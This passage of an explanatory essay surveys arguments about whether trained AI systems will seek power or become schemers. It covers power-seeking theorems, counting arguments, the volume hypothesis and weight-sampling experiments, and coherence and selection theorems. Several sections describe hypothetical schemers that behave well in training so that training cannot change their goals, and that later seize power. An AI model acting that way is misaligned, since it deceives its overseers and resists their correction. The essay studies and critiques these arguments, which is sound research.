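The count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Likewise, if we split the left outcome at the junction into nine variants, the left has 9 of the 12 outcomes, so it is best three times in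 four.

Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, suggests as a partial answer that outside such models, gaining power greatly increases the number of outcomes an agent can reach. An agent that cares about the outside world would have little use for thousands of ways to count sheep. But this answer requires knowing something about what the agent cares about, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed not to require this.

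### If the goals really were random

Even an AI with random goals may not be dangerous. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that its desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Under this assumption, no possible world is expected to satisfy Sia more than any other, Sia is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and how much it desires one world is independent of how much it desires another.

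In a single decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them protects its life or gains it resources. With more acts, the chances can differ, but if Sia can care about the acts themselves as well as their results, each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2<sup>n−1</sup> chance of being chosen. With four acts, that is at least 12.5% each.

The pattern at the junction reappears when Sia makes a sequence of choices. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. If its desire for each prize comes from the same distribution, the first prize is the best only one time in ten, so Sia passes it up nine times in ten. Gallow therefore accepts that random desires favour acts that allow more choices later.

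Gallow finds two other biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if its desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In many simple decisions, it is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. For example, suppose changing them would lead it to choose prize A, while keeping them would let it choose either A or B. Sia is then comparing one possible future with the better of two. If its desires for all three futures follow the same distribution, it keeps its present desires two times in three.

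A bias towards options that leave more choices later can favour risking death over staying safe. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. If there are at most nine rounds, Sia has ten possible plans: stop before any one of the nine rounds, or play them all. Only one plan begins with the safe option, so if every plan is equally likely, there is a 9 in 10 chance that Sia starts with roulette. It also isn't obvious that Sia would have more choices in a world without humans, since other agents often create decisions to make.

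Gallow also stresses that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably pick neither. But even a fairly small probability of catastrophe may matter. Tarsney (2025) remarks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

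Tarsney defends more of the original idea, defining an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position that offers more. If that position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

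Most real choices involve trade-offs, and in those the agent's goals matter again. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Option 1 lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Option 2 lets it raise one outcome to a 25% chance, leaving the other nine with a 1 in 12 chance each. The table gives the chance of an acceptable outcome for two kinds of agent.

| Agent's goals | Option 1 | Option 2 |
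|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes acceptable, one bad | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome acceptable, nine bad | 11% | 25% |

The easily pleased agent wants the power to prevent outcomes, while the fussy one wants the power to promote them. Even if we treat all ten outcomes alike, we don't know which kind of agent is more common, so we can't say which option a random agent would probably choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

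The argument is much more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Even then, serious downsides or a comfortable alternative could make seeking power less attractive. The theorems predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for such power and seeking it is risky. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order.

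### When goals come from training

A symmetric draw makes a goal exactly as likely as the same goal with its outcomes rearranged. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will get their goals this way, and training gives us strong reasons to think they won't. Thorstad illustrates the difference with a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we rearrange the person's values at random, a crime comes out best three times in four. Most people are much less likely than that to commit one, because their values didn't come from a random rearrangement. Listing more crimes increases the number of possible rearrangements but doesn't make the person more dangerous.

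Suppose training produces a goal that favours the left outcome at the junction in 90% of runs, and in the other 10% the goal is drawn symmetrically, so that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be best. The right is then best in 7.5% of runs instead of 75%. Replacing the three outcomes on the right with 99 raises this only to 9.9%, and no number of outcomes can raise it above 10%. Training could also favour the right. If 90% of runs produced goals that required the system to keep operating, only the right path avoided shutdown, and the rest were still symmetric, the right would be best in 97.5% of runs with three outcomes there.

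Thorstad is fairly optimistic about how training shapes AI systems, because language models understand a good deal about morality. Asked whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the acceptable answer, but it is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do. Thorstad also describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was wrong but hardly random, since keys had been useful in training.

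The reward function used in training also does not determine what the trained system will aim for. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training without ensuring that the network will pursue reward in new situations. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* therefore limits its prediction to systems that do optimise the reward they were trained on. Even for those systems, the prediction is about most reward functions, so it may not hold for the particular one that developers choose.

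The degree of power-seeking matters too. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system could value keeping its options open without being willing to disempower humanity to do so. To predict that it would be willing, we need to know how often training produces goals that outweigh everything else the system cares about. Arguments based on counting the goals that would make an AI a schemer need the same kind of evidence.

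## Can base rates be found by counting designs?

A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training to gain power later for its own goals. Nobody has measured what share of the systems that training could produce are schemers, so some researchers have tried to estimate it by counting the goals that would lead a system to scheme. A counting argument is an inference that the selected design probably has a property because more possible designs have it. Critics reply that the same reasoning leads to a plainly false prediction about neural networks. Experiments on small networks have since begun to identify what counting leaves out.

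### Two arguments for expecting schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) gives the best-known version of the argument. It compares four kinds of model that pursue goals, understand how they are being trained, and would all score well. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each training episode. The first kind wants gold coins. The second wants something that nearly always goes along with gold coins, and the third wants the reward itself. The fourth, the schemer, may want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time. It collects coins because it expects good scores to help it gain power later, for instance by keeping training from changing its goals.

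The "strict" counting argument then has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve it.
3. Among the possible models that score well, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

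The count depends on the condition in step 2. If training keeps changing a model's goals no matter how well it scores, or if the model never gets a chance to use its power, a model that wants paperclips may have no reason to collect coins. Most of the goals would then drop out of the count. Carlsmith thinks this could well happen.

The strict argument covers only models that get high reward, so it avoids the common mistake of treating every possible design as equally likely. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random.

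Carlsmith nevertheless doubts that step 4 follows from step 3. It follows if training is equally likely to produce each individual model, but the four kinds of model differ in ways that may affect what training produces. Suppose we want to guess where Bob ate, and his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. If we don't know what he prefers, we might treat each cuisine, rather than each restaurant, as equally likely. The number of restaurants would still matter somewhat, because a cuisine with more restaurants is more likely to include an exceptionally good one.

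Even a huge majority of schemers might not be hard to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of goals remaining. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel the majority, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But if schemers and non-schemers score equally well, a step may halve both groups and leave the odds at 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. The example shows how quickly selection against schemers could add up, but we still need evidence that training selects against them.

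Carlsmith is persuaded by the "hazy" argument rather than the strict one. He reasons that there seem to be many ways a model could end up as a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training won't select one. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal, and describes it as a mixture of the strict argument and agnosticism about which kind of model training favours. He uses the count only to identify scheming as a possibility worth worrying about. He wouldn't give much weight, for example, to the possibility that a model scores well because it wants its developers to get a raise, since so few goals would lead to it.

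The hazy argument is mainly a reason to stay agnostic. It doesn't supply a base rate, because "substantive weight" could mean 5% or 50%. Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 25% is a personal judgement that also draws on other arguments, including some about the route training takes.

### The same argument about overfitting

A network generalises if it does well on examples it did not see in training, and overfits if it does well only on the training examples. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on the blog AI Optimists, Belrose and Pope (2024) point out that a counting argument of the same form predicts overfitting. A network that generalises has to give particular answers to new questions, whereas one that overfits can answer them in almost any way. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this argument we should expect training to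 produce a network that overfits.

Their example is a network that learns to add two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions, and 19,999 possible sums. If we define a function as a complete list of answers, one for each question, the number of possible functions is

19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>

The training set has 992 questions. A function that gets all of them right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 questions, so about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions fit the training data perfectly. A typical one gets about 5,000 of the remaining questions right, which is no better than guessing. Only about 1 in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup> gets at least half of them right.

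Real networks trained on this problem do generalise. The counting argument also implies that larger networks generalise worse, because they can represent more of the bad functions, but wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones. Training therefore can't be anything like a random draw from the functions that fit the data.

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails in the same way. There are also "lots of ways" to overfit, and anyone who gave overfitting substantial weight for that reason would have been wrong. They conclude that the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

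### Equal chances of what?

Both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Belrose and Pope reject the rule altogether. It seems to work for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to come up. If we applied the rule to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect it to end up balanced on a corner much more often than it does. We could also divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", and conclude that any event has a 50% chance.

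The same problem affects the count of schemers. Suppose that a thousand goals lead to scheming, and that each of the three other kinds of model has only one goal. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 99.7%. If each of the four kinds is equally likely, it is 25%, and if we divide the models only into schemers and non-schemers, it is 50%. (Carlsmith's 25% doesn't come from this division.)

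*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post, illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| How we pick the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
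| Two random points on the circle | The second point falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| A random point on a random radius, with the chord at right angles to it | The point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| A random point in the disc as the chord's midpoint | The point is in the inner circle, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and each gives a different answer. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until we say how to draw the chord, and the post argues that the same is true of "a random AI goal". Describing a complicated mind by its goal introduces distortion, just as drawing the Earth on a flat map can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

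One reader objected that the choice of map hardly matters here, because minds that value human happiness have only a small share under almost any map. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. The reader then gave a more specific example, every possible setting of the weights in an enormous network of the same type as GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model). The reader said that some settings would be superintelligent, and that a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

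The author agreed that this was a more reasonable starting point, but gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it isn't very hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up one that reliably produces AI systems that don't kill us.

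The reader and the author disagreed less than they seemed to. The reader made up some numbers for illustration, in which a random superintelligent network had practically no chance of being friendly, one built from a pretrained model had about a 20% chance, and later training raised this to perhaps 50%. On these numbers, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on training. The author accepted that counting designs gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from the way training works. This position is weaker than Belrose and Pope's but easier to defend, because the odds rule always needs some starting odds.

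Counting might still work with a more limited principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests assigning equal probabilities only to the most fundamental possibilities, the ones that explain the rest. If an AI system had a "goal slot", a part that stores its goal separately from the machinery for achieving goals, the contents of the slot would explain its behaviour. We might then treat all possible contents as equally likely, but not all possible behaviours, and so predict schemers without also predicting overfitting.

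Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts, and machinery that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for the current one. They also argue that an objective inside a system need not be what the system as a whole pursues. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. That plan would exploit a flaw in the scoring, but the system would not be plotting to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

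The example shows that an internal objective can have odd and limited effects, but it covers only one kind of system. People often act on explicit goals, as when someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there. If future AI systems plan in a similar way, it will be natural to explain their behavior by their goals, whether or not they have a separate slot for goals. That would not make all goals equally likely.

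### What the comparison with overfitting leaves open

One reply is that the overfitting argument counts functions when it should count the settings of a network's weights that produce them. Many different settings can produce the same function, but the addition example counts each function once, however many settings produce it.

As a toy calculation, suppose a network is like a computer program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If memorising the training answers takes up half the space, the other 4 million bits can be anything, which allows 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> different programs. If a general method of addition takes up only a kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are free, which allows 2<sup>7,992,000</sup> programs. The programs that can add then outnumber the memorisers by 2<sup>3,992,000</sup> to 1, even though only one function adds correctly.

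In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting in this way is equivalent to favouring simplicity, and so predicts that networks will generalise. He thinks it still points towards schemers, because specifying that a system has some goal or other takes fewer bits than specifying that its goal is to be helpful. If the system is already capable of long-term planning and deception, almost any goal would lead it to the right answers in training. On the other hand, a program that behaves differently after training must be able to tell when training is over, which makes it longer. Even some defenders of counting weight settings admit that nobody understands the settings well enough to do the count for schemers.

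Carlsmith replies by returning to the example of Bob. Suppose the town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. We might have guessed that Bob spent last weekend at the cinema. Learning that he played golf instead shows that he likes golf, but gives us little reason to change our guess about where he ate. Similarly, finding that training avoids overfitting is little evidence about schemers unless the same tendency works against both. Carlsmith also thinks it would have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had trained a network.

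Other readers pointed out that researchers had to work to avoid overfitting. Researchers tried many methods and kept those that generalised, so today's networks succeed partly because people selected what worked. Nobody has done the same for scheming, and it may be harder, because a developer can detect overfitting with a set of new questions, while a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised. The strength of this reply depends on how well networks generalise without the refined methods, which experiments can measure.

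Goals can also generalise badly when skills generalise well. Another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Like the agent that hoarded keys, this one learned the wrong goal, which was to go right instead of to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The agent then learned the intended goal, even though an astronomical number of strange goals would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes replied that such an agent is far too simple to scheme, so its success is weak evidence about systems that could.

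### A minefield of bad networks

Networks that overfit badly are easy to make. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to sort examples into two classes. For some of the networks, training also rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would score 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5% on the test data. The poisoned networks were usually close to it in weight space, the space of all possible settings of the weights, so gradient descent had reached a good network despite the bad ones nearby.

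Something other than the training data must therefore favour the good network. A training method's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well is called its inductive bias. This bias could come from the route that gradient descent takes, or from the architecture, if the settings that generalise take up much more of weight space than those that don't. Chiang and colleagues proposed the second explanation in 2022 and called it the "volume hypothesis".

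We can't decide between them from the minefield experiment alone, because it shows only that bad networks are possible and near. But *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that the regions measured around networks trained on poisoned data were significantly smaller than those around ordinary networks.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, set out a strong form of the hypothesis, in which the probability of ending training with the weights θ is proportional to

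ρ(θ) × e<sup>−L(θ)</sup>

Here ρ(θ) is how likely the weights were before training, and L(θ) is the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. The formula works like the odds rule, with ρ as the base rate and e<sup>−L</sup> as the pass rate. If two groups of networks fit the data equally well, the odds between them are the ratio of their volumes, weighted by ρ. Scherlis and Belrose think this formula is probably false for real networks. They find it more realistic that training chooses between large regions in proportion to their volume, but does not choose this way within each region.

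### Sampling weights at random

The most direct test is "guess and check", in which researchers draw random weights instead of using gradient descent. When they find a network that fits the training data, they test it on new data. Chiang and colleagues found that such networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard and colleagues, compares whole distributions instead of average scores. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and uses a small batch of examples at each step.) The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights, stopped each one when it got every training example right, and recorded which function it had learned. They then compared how often training reached each function with how often random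 weights that fit the training data would produce it. The results suggest that training is approximately a random draw from the weights that fit the data, though the theoretical case relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks.

Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Peleg and Hein found that networks from guess and check generalised worse than those from gradient descent. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. In 2026 Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics to estimate the number of networks at each level of performance. In many of their models, most of the networks that fit the training data generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned gradient descent.

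Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues many more, so Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of sizes in between, using small pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Their simplest network had 75,958 weights, each +1 or −1. Guess and check would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and is less likely to accept a move to a combination of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of correction needed to even out the visits shows how many networks have each combination. The longest run took 27 days.

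The table gives test accuracy for the simplest network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all the networks that fit the training data perfectly.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

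Guessing among the ten digits would score 10%, and we would expect the same score from counting functions. But a typical network that fits three examples of each digit scores nearly 30%, even without gradient descent. The architecture therefore provides some of the inductive bias, although people chose the architecture too, and this kind of network was designed for images.

Gradient descent provides the rest. Its lead on the digits fell from 30 percentage points to 14 as the training set grew, and on clothing from 27 to 9. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that volume explains more as data increase. For a deeper network on the digits, however, the lead rose from 8 points to 13 between 300 and 600 images. The trend also depends on whether the networks are compared by percentage points or by the ratio of their mistakes. On the digits,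 the typical random network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the gradient descent network when there were 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when there were 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Theoretical results are mixed too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) examines matrix factorisation, a simplified problem often used as a stand-in for neural networks. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails when a network is very wide compared with its depth, so that gradient descent is necessary, and holds when the network is very deep compared with its width. Large language models differ greatly from both this problem and a network trained on 600 pictures, so it is still unknown how much volume and gradient descent each contribute to generalisation in those models.

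### The chance of drawing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose made an estimate for Pythia 31M, a real but very small language model with about 31 million weights. They started from the trained network and moved away in many random directions until its predictions had changed by more than a small amount. They used the distances to estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves almost the same. They estimated the chance that random starting weights would fall in this region at about 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>.

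The volume hypothesis is about which network training will find among those that fit the data, so the tiny probability of finding this one by luck counts against it only if rivals that fit equally well have much larger probabilities. The estimate also isn't the base rate of competent language models, because it covers only one network's particular behaviour. It leaves out all the other networks that predict text equally well, and even those elsewhere in weight space that behave identically, such as copies with their units in a different order.

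The comparison between networks is more useful. Scherlis and Belrose found that a poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million weights ended up in a smaller region than an ordinary one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The poisoned network's region was larger early in training and became smaller at about the point where that network began to do much worse on new data. Scherlis and Belrose caution that it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Their basic method usually gives figures that are far too low, and the improved version may too.

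### From accuracy to motives

These experiments show why the overfitting argument fails. The functions that fit the training data aren't equally likely, because the architecture and gradient descent both favour those that generalise. This is good evidence against any forecast that gives each function, or each goal, an equal chance.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about schemers, because they sort networks by their accuracy on new examples. A capable schemer would answer ordinary test questions as well as an honest model, so both would count as networks that generalise. To draw a conclusion about schemers, we would need to know what the networks that generalise have in common, and whether schemers lack it. The usual suggestion is that these networks are simple, but people disagree about whether simplicity favours schemers or honest models.

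The failure of the counting argument therefore doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%. Reaching that figure from even odds would take a filter strength of about 1,000 against schemers, or ten bits. Belrose and Pope offer some reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But they describe these reasons only briefly and don't estimate their strength. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count.

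Volume measurements might eventually provide some of that evidence. Scherlis and Belrose hope their methods will help detect scheming and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A researcher could train a model to behave like a schemer and compare its region with that of an ordinary model, as they did with the poisoned network. But a model trained to scheme may differ from one that came to scheme by itself, and comparing two regions would leave out all the other schemers and honest models.

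The starting point of training also matters. Many researchers expect scheming to be most likely in the later stages of training, which begin from a pretrained model instead of random weights. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. The probability of starting in that set is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, which is what the counting arguments were meant to estimate.

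## What does selection for performance guarantee about the winner?

If no competing design can score well without a given property, we don't need to measure how often training produces designs with that property, which would be hard to do.

Suppose one model in a million can read Finnish, and a developer keeps only models that pass a hard exam in translating Finnish. If only models that can read Finnish can pass, every model kept can read Finnish. But the exam doesn't select for a property that has no effect on the score. If 30% of the models that can read Finnish are honest, and honesty doesn't affect the score, 30% of the models kept are honest too.

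If even one non-reader in 100,000 passes because it has seen the answers, about ten non-readers will pass for every reader. A guarantee about the winner therefore requires something close to a proof.

### What a selection theorem claims

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme to prove what kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or a market will favour across a broad range of environments. Wentworth wants to know what parts an agent has (such as goals or a model of the world), what passes between those parts, and how they correspond to the physical system. A typical theorem assumes some of these answers and derives others.

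The theorem may show only that any design without a certain structure does worse than some alternative, with no reference to selection. To forecast that the chosen design will have that structure, we also have to assume that a design without it does worse in the actual environment, and that selection is strong enough to find the better design and keep it.

One of Wentworth's examples, the Kelly criterion, shows how much the environment affects which strategy wins. Suppose gamblers can repeatedly bet any share of their money, at even odds, on a coin that lands their way 60% of the time. Staking everything gives the highest average winnings, but leaves a gambler with less than a 1% chance of having any money after ten rounds. A gambler who always stakes half will typically lose about 3% a round, while one who always stakes 20% will typically gain about 2%. Over enough rounds, the 20% gambler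 almost certainly ends up richer than anyone who always stakes some other share. But if the richest gamblers are selected after a single round, they will be those who staked everything and won.

### Three taxi rides

The oldest example is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent poorer and otherwise back where it started. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a version that works on circular preferences:

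1. An agent in Berkeley prefers San Francisco, so it pays $50 for a taxi there.
2. In San Francisco it prefers San Jose, so it pays another $50.
3. In San Jose it prefers Berkeley, so it pays $50 to go back.

The agent has spent $150 to end up where it began, and it may be willing to repeat the cycle. By its own standards, it would have done better to do nothing.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a small theorem in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. Let A(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to move from x to y, with a negative number if someone would have to pay the agent. If no loop can drain its money, then for any three places

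A(x, y) + A(y, z) + A(z, x) ≤ 0

If the agent would pay for the first two moves, the third number must be negative. So an agent that nobody can pump has no circular preferences of this kind.

Other inconsistencies are less obvious. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Arbital shows how to charge someone for holding both preferences. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. With a switch set to A, the person wins $1 million on 90 to 99. With it set to B, they win $5 million on 91 to 99. Before the roll, they pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the first die shows a 9, A has become a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move it back and have spent two cents to return the switch to where it started.

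Selection can remove such behaviour without anyone recognising it as irrational. A programmer may notice the taxi bills, or training may reward a version of the agent that stays at home. But according to Arbital, an inconsistency may survive if it does no damage, if finding it takes more computing power than it wastes, or if selection fails to detect it.

There may also be nobody to exploit an agent's circular preferences, as Shah noted. If the agent meets all three taxi offers in only one task out of 10,000, these preferences cost it an average of 1.5 cents per task. That loss would hardly affect which agent is selected if the agents' results differ by several dollars for other reasons. The theorem proves that a loss is possible, but how strongly selection filters out circular preferences depends on how often the loss occurs and how large it is compared with everything else that affects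 the score.

### What consistency leaves open

People often draw the much stronger conclusion from money pumps that a highly selected AI system will maximise expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average, weighted by probability. Many researchers worry that such an agent would pursue a slightly wrong goal with disastrous results.

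Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that the conclusion rules out very little. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does next, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. Nobody can pump money out of this robot, yet it has no goal in the ordinary sense. We can likewise describe the taxi passenger as an agent that likes going round in circles and is willing to pay $150 to do it.

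A filter that removes only exploitable agents doesn't change the odds between agents with goals and twitching robots. Shah agrees that nobody would build the robot, but points out that this follows from what builders want, not from coherence. The usual reply is that training scores agents on results, so it eliminates those that waste resources on loops. That is a good argument where training does score results, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the scoring rather than on coherence.

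*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against Shah that pressure to be consistent pushes AI systems towards goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives an example of how this might happen. A creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a price of exactly twelve than to develop a desire for some strange sequence of red and blue balls. On this view, an agent becomes less conflicted but otherwise stays much as it was. So the process is unlikely to produce twitching robots, but we can't predict what the agent will want without knowing what it wanted before.

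### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenges an earlier step in the argument. Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety researchers cite and found none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, proves that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. It doesn't cover the risk of choosing a worse strategy. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes two of the four conditions.

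One of these is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option will make the agent prefer it. Someone who doesn't care which of two $10 pots they get will take the one with an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

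An agent with gaps could also fall into a money pump, but nothing forces it to. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

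The rule blocks every pump of this kind. Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and it knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead. If the agent lacks that knowledge, Thornley says, we can blame a loss on ignorance instead of on the preferences. That distinction matters more in philosophy than in training, because a training algorithm penalises the loss either way.

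Shah offered the small theorem above as a counterexample to Thornley's title. Thornley replied that it rules out circular preferences but not gaps in preferences, and the two agreed about the mathematics. Shah still objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" oddly and that critics had already questioned the assumption that an AI system has preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later made the disputed claim more precise and proved it false in general.

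In the 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for three of the four conditions, including completeness. But the book is about what rationality requires, and Thornley points out that its arguments for the other conditions assume completeness. If agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid the losses, selection against losses won't remove them. How many winners have gaps will then depend on how often training produces such agents.

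### Will powerful AI systems have faced enough selection?

All these arguments depend on strong selection. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) argues that any AI system powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong and general optimisation. It gives two supporting arguments, either of which would be enough. The first is that the practical ways of building such a system involve a great deal of optimisation. The second is that a system that powerful would go on to optimise itself.

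The thesis would be false if developers applied enormous computing power to known algorithms and somehow stopped the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky gave the thesis a 75% probability of being true.

It is unclear what that number covers. Shah would have said more than 95% on a natural reading, since nobody finds a powerful agent by chance. But on that reading the supposed exception also counts as highly optimised, because people have worked hard on known algorithms. A reader of Arbital's version of the page wondered whether "general" meant selection for many different traits or selection for general ability, and doubted that most powerful systems would have undergone such selection.

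The ambiguity matters because selection can be strong but narrow. A model trained for months on programming problems has been intensely selected for working code, but perhaps hardly at all for consistent preferences about cities. Yudkowsky is also cautious about relying on the prediction that an advanced agent will become coherent. Arbital's page on coherence advises that a plan for safe AI shouldn't depend on this without further safeguards.

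### What a capable agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

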